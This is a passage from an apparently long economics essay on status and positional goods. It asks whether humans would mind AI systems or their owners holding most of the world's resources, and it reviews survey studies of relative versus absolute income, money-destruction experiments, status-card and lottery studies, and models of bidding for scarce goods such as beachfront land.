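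Machine work that could pass as human would do similar damage. Alfano and Maffettone mention that the shirtmaker Charles Tyrwhitt will embroider a customer's initials on factory-made shirts, which makes them look handmade. They take this as a sign that people prize handwork, but it also suggests that sellers can imitate handwork cheaply.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect proof of human origin to become valuable for this reason. They divide the future economy into three parts. In the first, AI can measure the results of the work, as in driving a taxi, and costs fall towards the price of energy and computing. In the second, mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, so customers pay an expert to check the AI's work and accept liability for it. The third is the "status games economy", which depends on scarcity that people create deliberately.

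In that economy, cryptographic records would certify that a human had made something or taken part in it. Human involvement would become a Veblen good, which people want more because it is expensive. Knitting a scarf or pouring a coffee by hand would survive as a performance, showing customers that a person with limited attention has given them some of it. Catalini and colleagues compare this to painting after the invention of photography. Once a camera could record a scene cheaply, painters moved from accurate likeness towards Impressionism and abstraction, where buyers paid for an individual way of seeing.

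The equations in their paper describe the costs of automating and checking work, but not how much people would spend on status. The forecast can therefore only give the direction of the change.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments with Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would have no chance to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas's explanation is that work involving AI seems endlessly reproducible, however few copies exist.

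Imas combines this with the history of how spending changes as people get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat more. In an economic model that Imas relies on, rising incomes account for over three quarters of such shifts, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. Since a desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy, Imas expects richer people to spend more in a "relational sector" of teachers, nurses, therapists, craftspeople and others whose human presence is part of what the customer buys.

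The art experiment only partly supports this forecast. A unique AI-made print still gained 21%, so human origin adds to a good's exclusivity but isn't necessary for it. The bidders also grew up in a world where most admired art is made by humans, and later generations may feel differently. Imas thinks workers' overall share of income may well shrink even if the relational sector stays large. A musician could then have plenty of work and devoted listeners while the owners of machines received most of the world's income.

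If human time does become the main status good, humans own all of it, however small their share of everything else. AIs that wanted some would have to pay humans for it. That would leave fewer hours for other humans to buy, but it would also make humans richer.

### Rivalry among the rich

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where AI has gone well and nobody needs human labour. Status is one of the few old motives that might survive there. In Smith's summary, nobody has to work, but some people may do so anyway to raise their social status. Readsome's summary, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes a "billionaire's rat race" in which a neighbour's larger yacht makes your own feel smaller.

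In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that, within a century, people would be rich enough to work only 15 hours a week. Basu (2024) writes in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong* that Keynes underestimated how much people compete for status, and adds that the wealthy in particular often want to maintain their relative standing.

Still, working harder helps a billionaire overtake a neighbour only if the work earns money. If machines do every job better and more cheaply, the two would have to compete through investments, inheritance or political favours, or by selling the kind of human attention that Imas describes.

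The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom, like Frank, thinks people would be better off agreeing to stop some of this competition. Other contests, such as sport, are worth keeping for their own sake. The review notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It also cites Hirsch's forecast that positional goods would take a growing share of spending as societies got richer, and suggests that this may continue in an AI utopia.

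In Song's model of an automated economy, cheaper production raises the price of scarce goods only if people spend less in total on the goods that become cheap. Suppose AI halves the price of entertainment. If people respond by buying one and a half times as much, their total bill falls by a quarter, and they can use the savings to bid for beach houses. If they buy three times as much, the bill rises by half and they have less to spend on beach houses, which get cheaper.

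Spending shifts towards scarce goods when people can fully satisfy their other wants, but it shifts away from them if some of those wants, perhaps for computing power or life extension, grow faster than prices fall. Song leaves status rivalry out of the model but notes that it could keep people competing after they have had enough of everything else.

### Bidding against AI owners

For land and other goods in fixed supply, the outcome depends on who can pay. Suppose humans hold 1% of all wealth and spend a fraction α of it on beachfront land. The AI owners of the other 99% spend a fraction β of theirs. If everyone pays the same price per metre, each side gets land in proportion to its spending, so humans get

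0.01α / (0.01α + 0.99β)

of the beach. The next table gives the result for several values of β, and for larger human shares of wealth.

| Fraction AI owners spend (β) | Humans hold 1% of wealth | Humans hold 10% | Humans hold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times α | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Equal to α | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| A tenth of α | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| A hundredth of α | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

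Economic growth doesn't protect humans' share of beaches if AI owners want them as much as humans do. When total wealth grows a millionfold, so does the price of beaches. If humans together hold 1% of that wealth, they are only ten thousand times richer, so they can afford a hundredth of the beaches they have now. If AI owners don't want beaches, humans bid only against one another and keep them all.

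Humanity's share of wealth therefore matters for these goods only as far as the other holders want the same ones. Raising it from 1% to 50% would gain humans about half of the beach if AI owners spend the same fraction of their wealth on beachfront as humans do (β = α), and nothing if AI owners spend none (β = 0). Humans can also raise α, since their other wants would cost them little. If they put half of their wealth into beachfront and AI owners put in 1% of theirs, humans holding 1% of wealth would get about a third of the beach.

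The likely size of β varies by good. An AI system with its own aims has no obvious reason to want a Van Gogh or a front-row seat at a concert, but it could have many uses for land, energy and raw materials. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, argues that AI systems able to copy themselves would multiply until they were competing for whatever resources existed. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would then face "ten thousand other superintelligences with different plans". Schwitzgebel grants that some futures would have no such competition, but guesses that they would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to start it.

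β also depends on whether the AI owners are human. If a few thousand people own the AI systems, they will probably want the Van Gogh, the concert seat and the beach as much as anyone does, which would leave everyone else with about 1% of those goods. For the goods that confer most status among humans, a human elite is a more dangerous rival bidder than an AI system with alien tastes.

Owning the scarce good at the start helps humans less than one might expect. Suppose humans own every beach but only 1% of everything else, and that humans and AI owners each spend a tenth of their wealth on beachfront. In Song's model, the beaches are then worth a tenth of all wealth, so humans hold about 11% of the total. They also use only about 11% of the beach, because they sell or rent out the rest to AI owners, who offer more than it is worth to the humans.

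A rule against selling would change that. Song considers a publicly owned good that people obtain with points they cannot trade, so access depends on who receives points, not on wealth. If a government gave beach points only to humans, humans would have every beach to themselves even if they held 1% of wealth or less. The disadvantages are that equal points ignore who wants the good most, and the ban on trading prevents exchanges that both sides would welcome.

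For someone worried about a few particular goods, such a rule would take far fewer resources than preserving humanity's share of everything. But it would work only if the government could enforce it against the holders of the other 99%.

### More ladders to climb

Alexander's advice to seek some distinction other than wealth works only if there are enough other distinctions for everyone. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, thinks there may be more of them in future. He draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that society is a cluster of "fields", each with its own hierarchy and idea of excellence. People compete mainly inside their field, which is why a junior academic feels little envy of a hedge fund manager. The internet helped fans of marble racing and of flags find one another, and AI could support still smaller groups by making tools and goods for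 tiny audiences at almost no cost.

Tarko (2026), in *Polycentric status contests*, reaches a similar conclusion by modeling how suppliers respond when the price of positional goods changes. In the model, markets tend to split the worst kinds of positional good into competing hierarchies and to eliminate some positional goods altogether. The most damaging status competitions also turn into more beneficial competitions for prestige. Tarko thinks governments often do the opposite by propping up a single hierarchy.

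Adding more status contests makes people better off overall only if they care most about the contests they do well in. Each contest is zero-sum, so the wins and losses across all of them still add up to zero. Suppose Ann beats Ben at chess and Ben beats Ann at cooking, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. If both care equally about the two contests, each ends up with zero. If Ann gives chess 90% of the weight and Ben gives cooking 90%, each ends up with 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

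New status hierarchies can replace the old ones only if rank in a small field matters to its members as much as rank in the wider world would have. People must also be able to keep creating new fields, because status within each one can be very unequal. Willemyns gives the example of fountain pen reviewers, the best of whom does not share an audience with the tenth best.

Wealth makes it hard for small fields to matter that much, because it carries over from one field to another. Suppose Ann is also richer than Ben, and both give wealth 80% of the weight and their own best subject 20%. Ann now scores 1 and Ben −0.6. Ben stays behind however many new hobbies he takes up, as long as he gives wealth that much weight.

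Political power is even harder to multiply. A country can have thousands of chess clubs but only one national government, and people who take no interest in the contest for office still have to obey whoever wins. Schwitzgebel says that no technology can supply everyone with positional goods or control over others, and thinks Bostrom underplays the importance of both.

Wealth can also bring power without bringing income. Song notes that owning computing capacity may bring political influence, control over data or the ability to shut others out, even when the capacity earns no rent. If AI systems with their own aims held 99% of resources, humans could still run their own chess leagues, orchestras and beauty contests and rank as high in them as people do now, though they might feel outranked by the machines. But even the most admired cellist might have no more say than anyone else in what happened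 to the resources the AI systems held.

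## Surveys on absolute and relative income

Most estimates of how much people value standing come from surveys that ask them to choose between imaginary societies. The best-known question asks people to choose between a relative world, where they earn more than other people, and an absolute world, where they earn less than other people but more than they would in the relative world.

### The two-worlds question

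Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the relative world, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the absolute world, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town* reports that 48% chose the relative world, where they would be able to buy half as much but would earn twice as much as others.

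Some retellings report this as a majority. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a popular book by Häring and Storbeck, *Economics 2.0* (2009), in which most of the students questioned prefer to earn $50,000. That is wrong for the whole sample but could be true of the students in it, because Solnick and Hemenway, as quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Mea Culpa*, say that students made relative choices more often than faculty or staff.

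*Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) used the same amounts again, and the share choosing the relative world was also lower, at 33%. When every amount was multiplied by four, the share was 48%, according to a reader of Overcoming Bias who copied out the questions.

In December 2022, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck ran a much larger online survey of 1,552 people aged 18 to 75 in Germany, reported in *Revisiting Positional Choice* (2024). They asked about monthly income after tax and let people answer that they had no preference.

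| Survey | Relative world | Absolute world | Chose relative world |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 | $50,000; others $25,000 | $100,000; others $200,000 | 48% |
| United States, 2005 | $50,000; others $25,000 | $100,000; others $200,000 | 33% |
| United States, 2005 | $200,000; others $100,000 | $400,000; others $800,000 | 48% |
| Germany, 2022 | €3,000; others €2,000 | €4,000; others €6,000 | 33% |

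These answers put only a rough limit on γ, the degree of positionality. If satisfaction follows the ratio formula, a person prefers the relative world when their γ is above one third in the American questions and above 0.26 in the German question. A large minority of respondents, but not a majority, were above the threshold in each of the four cases.

The rise from 33% to 48% in 2005 is only weak evidence that standing matters more to people once they have plenty of money. If it does, that would matter to the argument about share, because AI might make everyone rich. But the 1998 survey got 48% with the smaller amounts, so answers to the same question can differ between surveys by as much as answers to the two questions differed in 2005. Solnick and Hemenway also found in 2005 that respondents' own incomes made no significant difference. In Germany, people who were satisfied with their income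 chose the relative world slightly more often, but people with high incomes did not.

### Which goods people compare

The 1998 survey used the same method for things other than income. Respondents cared most about relative position in their own attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor. They cared least about it in vacation time, where 85% wanted as many weeks as possible even if others had more. Hemenway suggested that position matters most for things that help people get other things, as money does, and less for things they enjoy for their own sake.

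In 2005, 62% of respondents chose the relative world, where they had less in absolute terms but more than others, for clothes to wear to job interviews. People cared least about position for things such as health, safety and unpleasant dental procedures. They mostly wanted less of bad things like dental procedures, regardless of how much others had.

Solnick and Hemenway also found that respondents chose relative standing over absolute amount more often for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones. Some of these questions compared the respondent's community or country with others, so people may care about the standing of groups they belong to. Humanity's share of resources would also be a comparison between groups, though a very different one from comparing neighbourhood playgrounds.

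In Germany, relative choices were most common for income (32.8%), closely followed by a child's IQ, a child's school grades and the value of one's home. They were least common for leisure (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative world than the absolute one. Bogaerts and Pandelaere (2013), in *Less is more*, suggest that such differences arise because people care more about position when they need a comparison to judge how good something is. An IQ score means little without an average, but anyone can tell whether a week off was pleasant. If this explanation is right, people might well judge their holdings in space by what others had, since few could say what a galaxy is worth to them.

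Behringer and colleagues also checked whether these choices were related to how much people compare themselves with others. They asked people how far they agreed with three statements, such as that they often compare their popularity with other people's. Each extra point on the resulting seven-point scale raised the chance of a relative choice by about 4 percentage points for income and for a child's IQ, and by less for leisure. There was no clear effect for debt. So the question seems to measure what its designers intended, though many people who chose the relative world must have had other reasons too.

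### Estimates from repeated choices

A single choice shows only whether someone's γ is above or below a certain value. In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2001, published in a journal in 2005), Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman narrowed the range by asking 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to make several choices each. The students chose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content, which was meant to keep them from thinking about their own circumstances.

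In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, or about $1,000, and the average income was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over seven questions. Suppose a student preferred B when the grandchild earned 285,000 there, but preferred A when the grandchild earned only 270,000 in B. That student would give up between 5% and 10% of the grandchild's income to put the grandchild above the average instead of below it, which corresponds to a γ between 0.125 and 0.25.

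The mean γ was 0.45, but few students were close to it. After Alpizar and colleagues removed inconsistent answers, 44% of students had a γ below 0.125 and 31% had a γ of at least 1. If those 31% meant what they said and included AI systems among the people they compared themselves with, no amount of growth would compensate them for a fall in humanity's share.

Some of the extreme answers are hard to take literally. In the last question, the grandchild earned a third less in society B than in society A, and exactly five sixths of the average in both. The 31% who chose B anyway may have cared about the gap in colones, which was smaller in B, or may have decided to choose B every time. At the other extreme, 22% chose A in the first question, where the only difference was that other people were richer in A. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students used a simple rule to save effort, or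 because they liked to think of themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status.

In Alpizar and colleagues' questions about particular goods, the grandchild's employer provided the goods as a perk. The mean γ was 0.56 for housing, 0.55 for cars, and 0.41 for both vacation and insurance. This order is expected, since neighbours can see a car but not an insurance policy. The differences are small, though, perhaps because survey respondents are told what others have, which makes every good equally visible. The differences matter for Frank's proposed luxury tax, which depends on some goods being more positional than others. With vacation untaxed, Alpizar and colleagues calculate a corrective tax of about 30% on cars and housing and almost none on insurance.

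The surveys are less clear about who cares most about standing. In Costa Rica, women, left-wing voters and students whose parents earned less cared most. In Germany, men and women hardly differed, and supporters of the conservative CDU/CSU were 12 percentage points more likely than people with no party preference to choose the relative world for income. Carlsson and Qin report that an earlier study found very small differences between Chinese and American students.

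### Feeling rich and looking rich

None of these surveys separates two reasons for wanting to be richer than others: self-image, the satisfaction of being richer even if nobody else knows, and social image, the satisfaction of having others see you as richer. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding a third fact to each option, what other people believe your income to be.

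In one example, the average income in a country is $200,000, and you can either earn $100,000 and have everyone know it, or earn $90,000 and have everyone believe you earn $120,000. If you choose the second option, you give up $10,000 to look 20% richer.

Bottan and colleagues ran five experiments on income, school grades and car safety, in which 4,934 Americans made 23,334 choices. The main results on income come from one experiment, in which 976 people made 4,710 choices. Each person saw up to five pairs of options, with incomes between $10,000 and $60,000. The researchers told participants that prices, jobs and working hours were the same in both options.

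On average, people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower the average income in their country by 1%, so γ is 0.164. They would give up 0.259% to make others believe they earned 1% more.

To compare self-image (being richer relative to others) with social image (looking richer relative to others), Bottan and colleagues assume that people judge both their real income and their apparent income against the average. A 1% fall in the average improves both, so it should be worth as much as the two motives combined. But people valued it at only 0.164% of their income, less than the 0.259% they would pay for looking richer alone. The estimate for self-image is therefore slightly below zero. Since that estimate is imprecise, Bottan and colleagues report that self-image is at most 19.3% as important as social image.

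That limit may be too low for self-image alone. Bottan and colleagues estimate that 41.4% of participants would rather have richer peers, and suggest that these people value the better public services that a richer society can afford. Those services make a fall in average income less attractive, and the subtraction counts this against self-image. Some people may therefore mind being poorer than others but mind bad schools more. If so, they might resent rich AI systems that paid no taxes more than they resent rich neighbours.

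About 31% of respondents would rather have others think they earn less. Bottan and colleagues suggest that these respondents want to avoid jealousy, crime and requests for money.

The experiments on grades and cars also found that people care about appearances. They would accept a grade average 0.95 points lower to have others believe it was one point higher. For car safety, the equivalent was only 0.14 points. But in both cases people preferred to live among others with better grades and safer cars, so the results gave no sign that they wanted to actually be ahead.

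### Asking people to predict others' choices

In the main income experiment, participants predicted which option most other participants would choose, rather than stating their own preference, and earned an extra $2 for accurate predictions. Bottan and colleagues used this design because people may be ashamed to admit that they want to look rich and find it easier to attribute that wish to others, and because the money gives participants a reason to think carefully. The method relies on people projecting their own preferences onto others.

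When Bottan and colleagues asked a separate group of 947 people directly about their own preferences, the result for social image reversed. These people would give up about 0.12% of their income to have others think they earned 1% less. Their γ was about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For grades, both methods gave broadly the same results, which Bottan and colleagues attribute to there being less shame in wanting to look clever.

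Bottan and colleagues conclude that people's direct answers understate their concern for status, but their predictions about others could also overstate it. Bottan and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people described their own concern for status as minor compared with other people's, and they interpret this as evidence that people hide their vanity. But people may sincerely believe that others are vainer than they are, in which case their predictions reflect a stereotype rather than a preference. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the true γ could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

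The next table repeats the earlier calculation for a millionfold expansion, with AI systems counted in the average, for each of the survey estimates.

| Estimate | γ | Smallest share that leaves people no worse off than today | Growth that makes up for a halved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottan and colleagues, asked about themselves | 0.05 | 0.0002% | 2.1-fold |
| Bottan and colleagues, predicting others | 0.16 | 0.001% | 2.3-fold |
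| The same, only people who understood the instructions | 0.25 | 0.003% | 2.5-fold |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.05% | 3.5-fold |

Even the highest estimate of γ is well below two thirds. People who kept 1% would be worse off than today only if γ were above two thirds. But these estimates are averages, and a minority of people have a γ near 1.

### Who is watching

If people mainly want others to see them as rich, the effect of AI wealth on their standing depends on who those others are. Human observers may have little reason to rank people against AI. If AI systems held 99% of everything, that would not help anyone tell which of their neighbours were successful, because it would be equally true for all of them.

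AI wealth would matter more if it belonged to a few humans, or if people began to care what AI systems thought of them. Someone who wanted the respect of an AI system that owned a galaxy might struggle to earn it by being rich by human standards.

People concerned with their self-image could resent machines owning nearly everything, even if no other human thought less of them for it. This motive gives the most direct support for preserving humanity's share, but Bottan and colleagues found little evidence for it. Their survey did not mention AI, so applying this finding to AI is only an inference from how people respond to richer humans.

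### Weaknesses of the surveys

Nobody in these surveys gave up any income. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Rubião (2026) asked people about a real decision they were facing, such as whether to move to another city for better pay. Of those who had decided a month later, 74.3% had done what they said they preferred. This is some reassurance about stated choices in general, but these people were deciding about their own lives and presumably knew what was at stake. People don't choose their country's average income, so they have had less reason to think about it.

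In the same study, people greatly overestimated how much satisfaction money brings. They expected a 20% rise in income to raise their life satisfaction by 6.8 points out of 100, while the research that Perez-Truglia and Rubião showed them puts the effect at about one point. One explanation the researchers give is that people don't foresee that their standard of comparison will rise with their income. If so, some people who choose the absolute world will be less satisfied there than they expect, and the surveys understate how much comparisons affect satisfaction.

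Respondents may also misunderstand the question. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if a society can produce only so much, earning twice as much as others gets you more goods than earning half as much, whatever the number of dollars. Someone who reasons like this will choose the higher relative income to be richer in absolute terms, even though prices are the same in both of the question's scenarios. Another commenter pointed out that people who think this way should answer both 2005 income questions the same way, because the ratios are the same. The results of the two questions differed by 15 points, so this mistake cannot explain all the answers.

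Bottan and colleagues tested for the same misunderstanding. One of their three comprehension questions asked whether houses cost more when average income is higher, and the correct answer was no. About 31% of participants in the five experiments got fewer than two of the three questions right on the first attempt. Excluding them raised γ from 0.16 to 0.25, whereas it should have lowered γ if confusion about prices were behind the wish for poorer peers. Because the surveys hold prices fixed, they measure how much people dislike the comparison itself, not how much they lose by being outbid for scarce goods.

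Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, are much more sceptical. Drawing on their own extensive surveys, they argue that answers depend on how a survey is structured and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. The reversal in Bottan and colleagues' results supports the first claim.

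The original question also fails to offer a world in which everyone earns the same. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine about his five-year-old son, who came home from a party with three presents while the birthday boy had received five. The son said he would have preferred one each. He only wanted to avoid having less than his friend, but in a two-worlds survey he might well choose the relative world and look like someone who wants to be ahead. The difference matters for humanity's share, because someone who only minds being behind would be content if humans and AI systems held half each.

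The "others" in these survey questions are ordinary people, and the amounts are ordinary incomes. Behringer and colleagues define others as average people in society, while Bottan and colleagues use the average income in the respondent's country. The largest gap in Bottan and colleagues' income questions is between a personal income of $10,000 and an average of $60,000. None of these surveys includes a choice between the respondent's present life and one in which they are ten thousand times richer but AI systems own 99% of everything.

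## Experiments and market behaviour with real money

Economists have also studied people who spend real money on relative standing, in laboratory games with a few pounds at stake and in everyday decisions about credit cards, cars and where to live.

### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people pay to destroy other people's money. Their 116 subjects, mostly students, played in groups of four, mainly at the University of Warwick. Everyone first won or lost money by betting. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received extra money, so they had about £11 each before the final stage, while the other two had about £6 each. The players could then anonymously destroy as much of one another's money as they could afford. Destroying £1 cost 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p, depending on the session, and brought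 the destroyer no money.

In the main sessions, 62.5% of players paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player had 48.7% of their earnings destroyed. Players were about as likely to destroy money at a price of 25p as at 2p, though Zizzo and Oswald had assumed that 25p would put nearly everyone off. Players did destroy less at 25p, an average of £3.15 each, compared with £5.64 at the lower prices.

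A simple wish for standing does not predict that the number of destroyers stays the same at every price. Suppose each player's satisfaction is their own money minus γ times the average of the other three players' money. Destroying £1 lowers that average by 33p, so it is worth doing only if the price is below γ/3. A player with γ = 0.25 would destroy money at 2p and 5p but not at 10p or 25p. For the number to stay the same, nearly all players would need a γ either below 0.06 or above 0.75. That is possible, since the Costa Rican students also clustered at the extremes, but players more likely had other motives.

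Zizzo and Oswald think the main motive for destroying other players' money was resentment of undeserved gains. Players who had received no extra money destroyed the others' gifts much more readily than the others' winnings from bets. The favoured players did the opposite, apparently because they expected an attack and wanted to retaliate in advance. One of them wrote in a questionnaire, "So I fried them first". Zizzo and Oswald concede that their experiment cannot cleanly separate resentment of gifts from resentment of wealth, because the players with gifts were nearly always the richest.

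If people treat AI wealth the same way, they might care more about how AI systems came to own 99% of everything than about the share itself. They might resent a windfall but accept a fortune the systems had earned by curing diseases. Their concern would then be fairness, and keeping humanity's share high is only one way to satisfy it.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove every ordinary reason for destroying money. Two players each received some money and, over repeated rounds, decided at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destruction earned nothing, punished no wrongdoing and reduced no inequality. In one version, some money also disappeared at random, so players could hide what they had done, and they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When players could see who was responsible, destruction soon died out, which Abbink and Sadrieh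 attribute to fear of retaliation.

*The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports a version of the experiment in which two players with equal money meet only once and must pay to destroy each other's money. Players did so significantly more often when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to. Some people may therefore want to harm others but hold back when they would feel responsible. Since the players start out equal, destroying the other's money also puts a player ahead, so these experiments cannot show whether people want to be ahead or simply enjoy doing harm.

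Some people care mainly about not being last. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people places in a ranking by money. Those in last place accepted gambles that could lift them out of it, while people elsewhere in the ranking rejected the same gambles. In another game, people could give money to others at no cost to themselves, and those second from last were the least likely to give it to the person below them.

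This preference gives people little reason to preserve humanity's share if they rank themselves as individuals. Someone has to come last among humans whatever AI systems own, and richer machines would not put anyone else in last place. The preference would matter more if people saw humanity and AI as two rivals, since humanity would then be last with less than half of the resources.

### Paying to help others

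Charness and Rabin, and later Engelmann and Strobel, asked people to choose between different divisions of money. Many chose the division with the largest total or the one that was best for the poorest person, and some of Charness and Rabin's subjects gave up their own money to do so. People with these preferences would have no reason to slow growth just to stay ahead of machines.

To find out which pattern is more typical, economists often use a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two people, it is

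U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own money and y is the other person's. The weight α measures how much someone minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. A spiteful person, who enjoys being ahead, has a negative β. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of these weights from 40 articles. The averages were 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β, so the average subject dislikes both being behind and being ahead.

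With those weights, a person who is behind would pay up to 32p to destroy £1 belonging to the person ahead. When ahead, the same person would pay up to 49p to give £1 to the person behind. So the same preferences may lead people to destroy money in an experiment where they are behind and give it away in one where they are ahead.

Dislike of being ahead (β) shows up more consistently than dislike of being behind (α). About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, compared with about 15% for β. When Nunnari and Pozzi corrected for possible publication bias, α fell to 0.340 and β rose to 0.400.

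Suppose a person with the uncorrected average weights treats humanity and AI as the two people in the model. If total resources are fixed, 85% of the benefit of raising humanity's share from 1% to 99% comes from the rise to 50%. Above 50%, discomfort at being ahead would cancel most of the benefit of having more resources. This person would accept a fall in humanity's share from 100% to 50% if the total grew by 34%. Someone who cared only about the amount of resources humanity had would need the total to double.

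But this person would mind being far behind. However large the economy became, they would need humans to have about 24% of it to feel as well off as today. The model is hard to believe at such extremes, for the same reason as the difference formula. It implies that humans with 1% of everything would give up nearly a third of what they had to lower AI's holdings by 1%.

Also, few people are likely to feel guilty about owning more than a machine does. The subjects in these experiments divided money with other people, who could enjoy it. Without that guilt, β would be zero, and a person would value each gain above 50% as much as someone who cares only about the amount. But even then, the average results don't suggest that people would pay extra to get further ahead.

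Small stakes make all of these experiments a poor guide to decisions about economic growth. Zizzo and Oswald's players could lose only a few pounds, which they had gained within the past hour. Zizzo and Oswald point out that in experiments where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing, people behave in much the same way with large sums as with small ones. But even the largest sums in such experiments are worth far less than what AI might provide, such as a cure for cancer.

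The experiments may be a better guide to the choices people would make once they had everything else they wanted, because further resources might then change their lives as little as a few pounds changes a student's. Some might then give up a good deal of extra wealth to keep a rival from getting further ahead, as Zizzo and Oswald's players did.

### Status goods and neighbours

Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, measured what people pay for prestige in an ordinary purchase. They worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally requires an income of about $35,500 a year. The bank telephoned 835 of its gold card holders and offered them all the benefits of the platinum card for an extra $26 a year. Some were offered an actual platinum card, and others were offered the same benefits on a new gold card that looked just like their old one.

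Of the customers offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the same benefits on a gold card. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that the average customer valued the card's status at about $15.50 a year, though they call this figure "merely suggestive". That is about 0.04% of the income the card normally requires. The card is only one of many ways to look rich, so we can infer little from this estimate about how much people spend on status altogether.

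Platinum-card holders also made a larger share of their purchases where other people could see the card. In the bank's records, gold-card holders with the highest credit limit made 11.4% of their transactions in places such as restaurants and bars, and the share was about 6 percentage points higher for platinum-card holders with the lowest limit. Nearly half of the platinum customers who paid with the card in a restaurant gave up discounts or cashback they would have earned with another of their cards.

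In another experiment, the bank offered 93 platinum-card holders a more expensive "diamond" card with no new features. Among those told that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41% accepted, compared with 22% of the others. The change left their platinum cards working as well as before but made them a weaker sign of high income.

This is a clear case of people losing status because of what others have, but it happened because observers could no longer tell them apart from people with lower incomes. A rich AI system would not cause that confusion.

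Machines could still affect the demand for status indirectly. In an online experiment with 405 people, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some to describe an event that had made them proud and the rest to describe their media habits. The first group was less keen on vouchers for luxury clothes. If being outdone by machines lowered people's self-esteem, they might compete harder with one another for status.

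Each week, the Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the participants who live there. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011) compared what winners and the people living near them bought afterwards. Most winners of a BMW sold it or took cash instead, but the prizes still influenced the neighbours. According to an earlier version of the study that the economist Chris Blattman quotes, having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by nearly 7 percentage points and lowered the average age of its main car by half a year.

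Because the lottery chooses postcodes at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect richer people living near one another. It is less clear that the neighbours were competing. Bursztyn and colleagues note that results like this could also come from advertising, learning about a product from other people, or thinking more about cars. For example, a household might visit a car dealer because the winner next door recommended it.

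Even if envy explains the whole effect in the lottery study, people were reacting to a neighbour's good fortune. The study does not show how they would react to wealth they never saw, such as an AI system's holdings in a distant data centre or another solar system. They might react more strongly to a household robot with its own bank account than to an unseen system that owned most of the galaxy.

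### Where people choose to live

Migration changes a person's relative position, often with much more at stake than in a laboratory. In a short blog post, *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, the economist David Friedman points out that someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one usually becomes richer in absolute terms but falls in relative position. Someone who moves the other way can expect the opposite. Friedman says he has no data, but his impression is that far more people move from poor countries to rich ones than the reverse. He concludes that absolute wealth matters more than relative wealth, at least for the choices migrants face.

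The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument in his introduction to Coate's *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, a guest post on his blog. He says people could easily raise their relative income by moving to a poorer area but almost never do. However, poorer areas often have worse schools and more crime, so people who avoid them may still care about their relative income.

In *Choosing Your Pond* (2017, published in a journal in 2022), Bottan and Perez-Truglia separated relative income from other features of a place. They surveyed 1,080 American medical students who were about to choose where to do their residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Residencies usually last several years and pay about the same everywhere, roughly $54,000 at the time, but that salary gives a doctor a higher rank in some cities than in others.

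The students named their two favourite programmes and estimated the cost of living and their earnings rank in each city. Bottan and Perez-Truglia then gave them figures from one of two official data sources, chosen at random, before asking which programme they expected to put first. Because the sources differed slightly, some students came to expect a higher rank than others considering the same city. The researchers could therefore test whether rank itself affected the students' choices. The main results held up in this test, though they were less precise.

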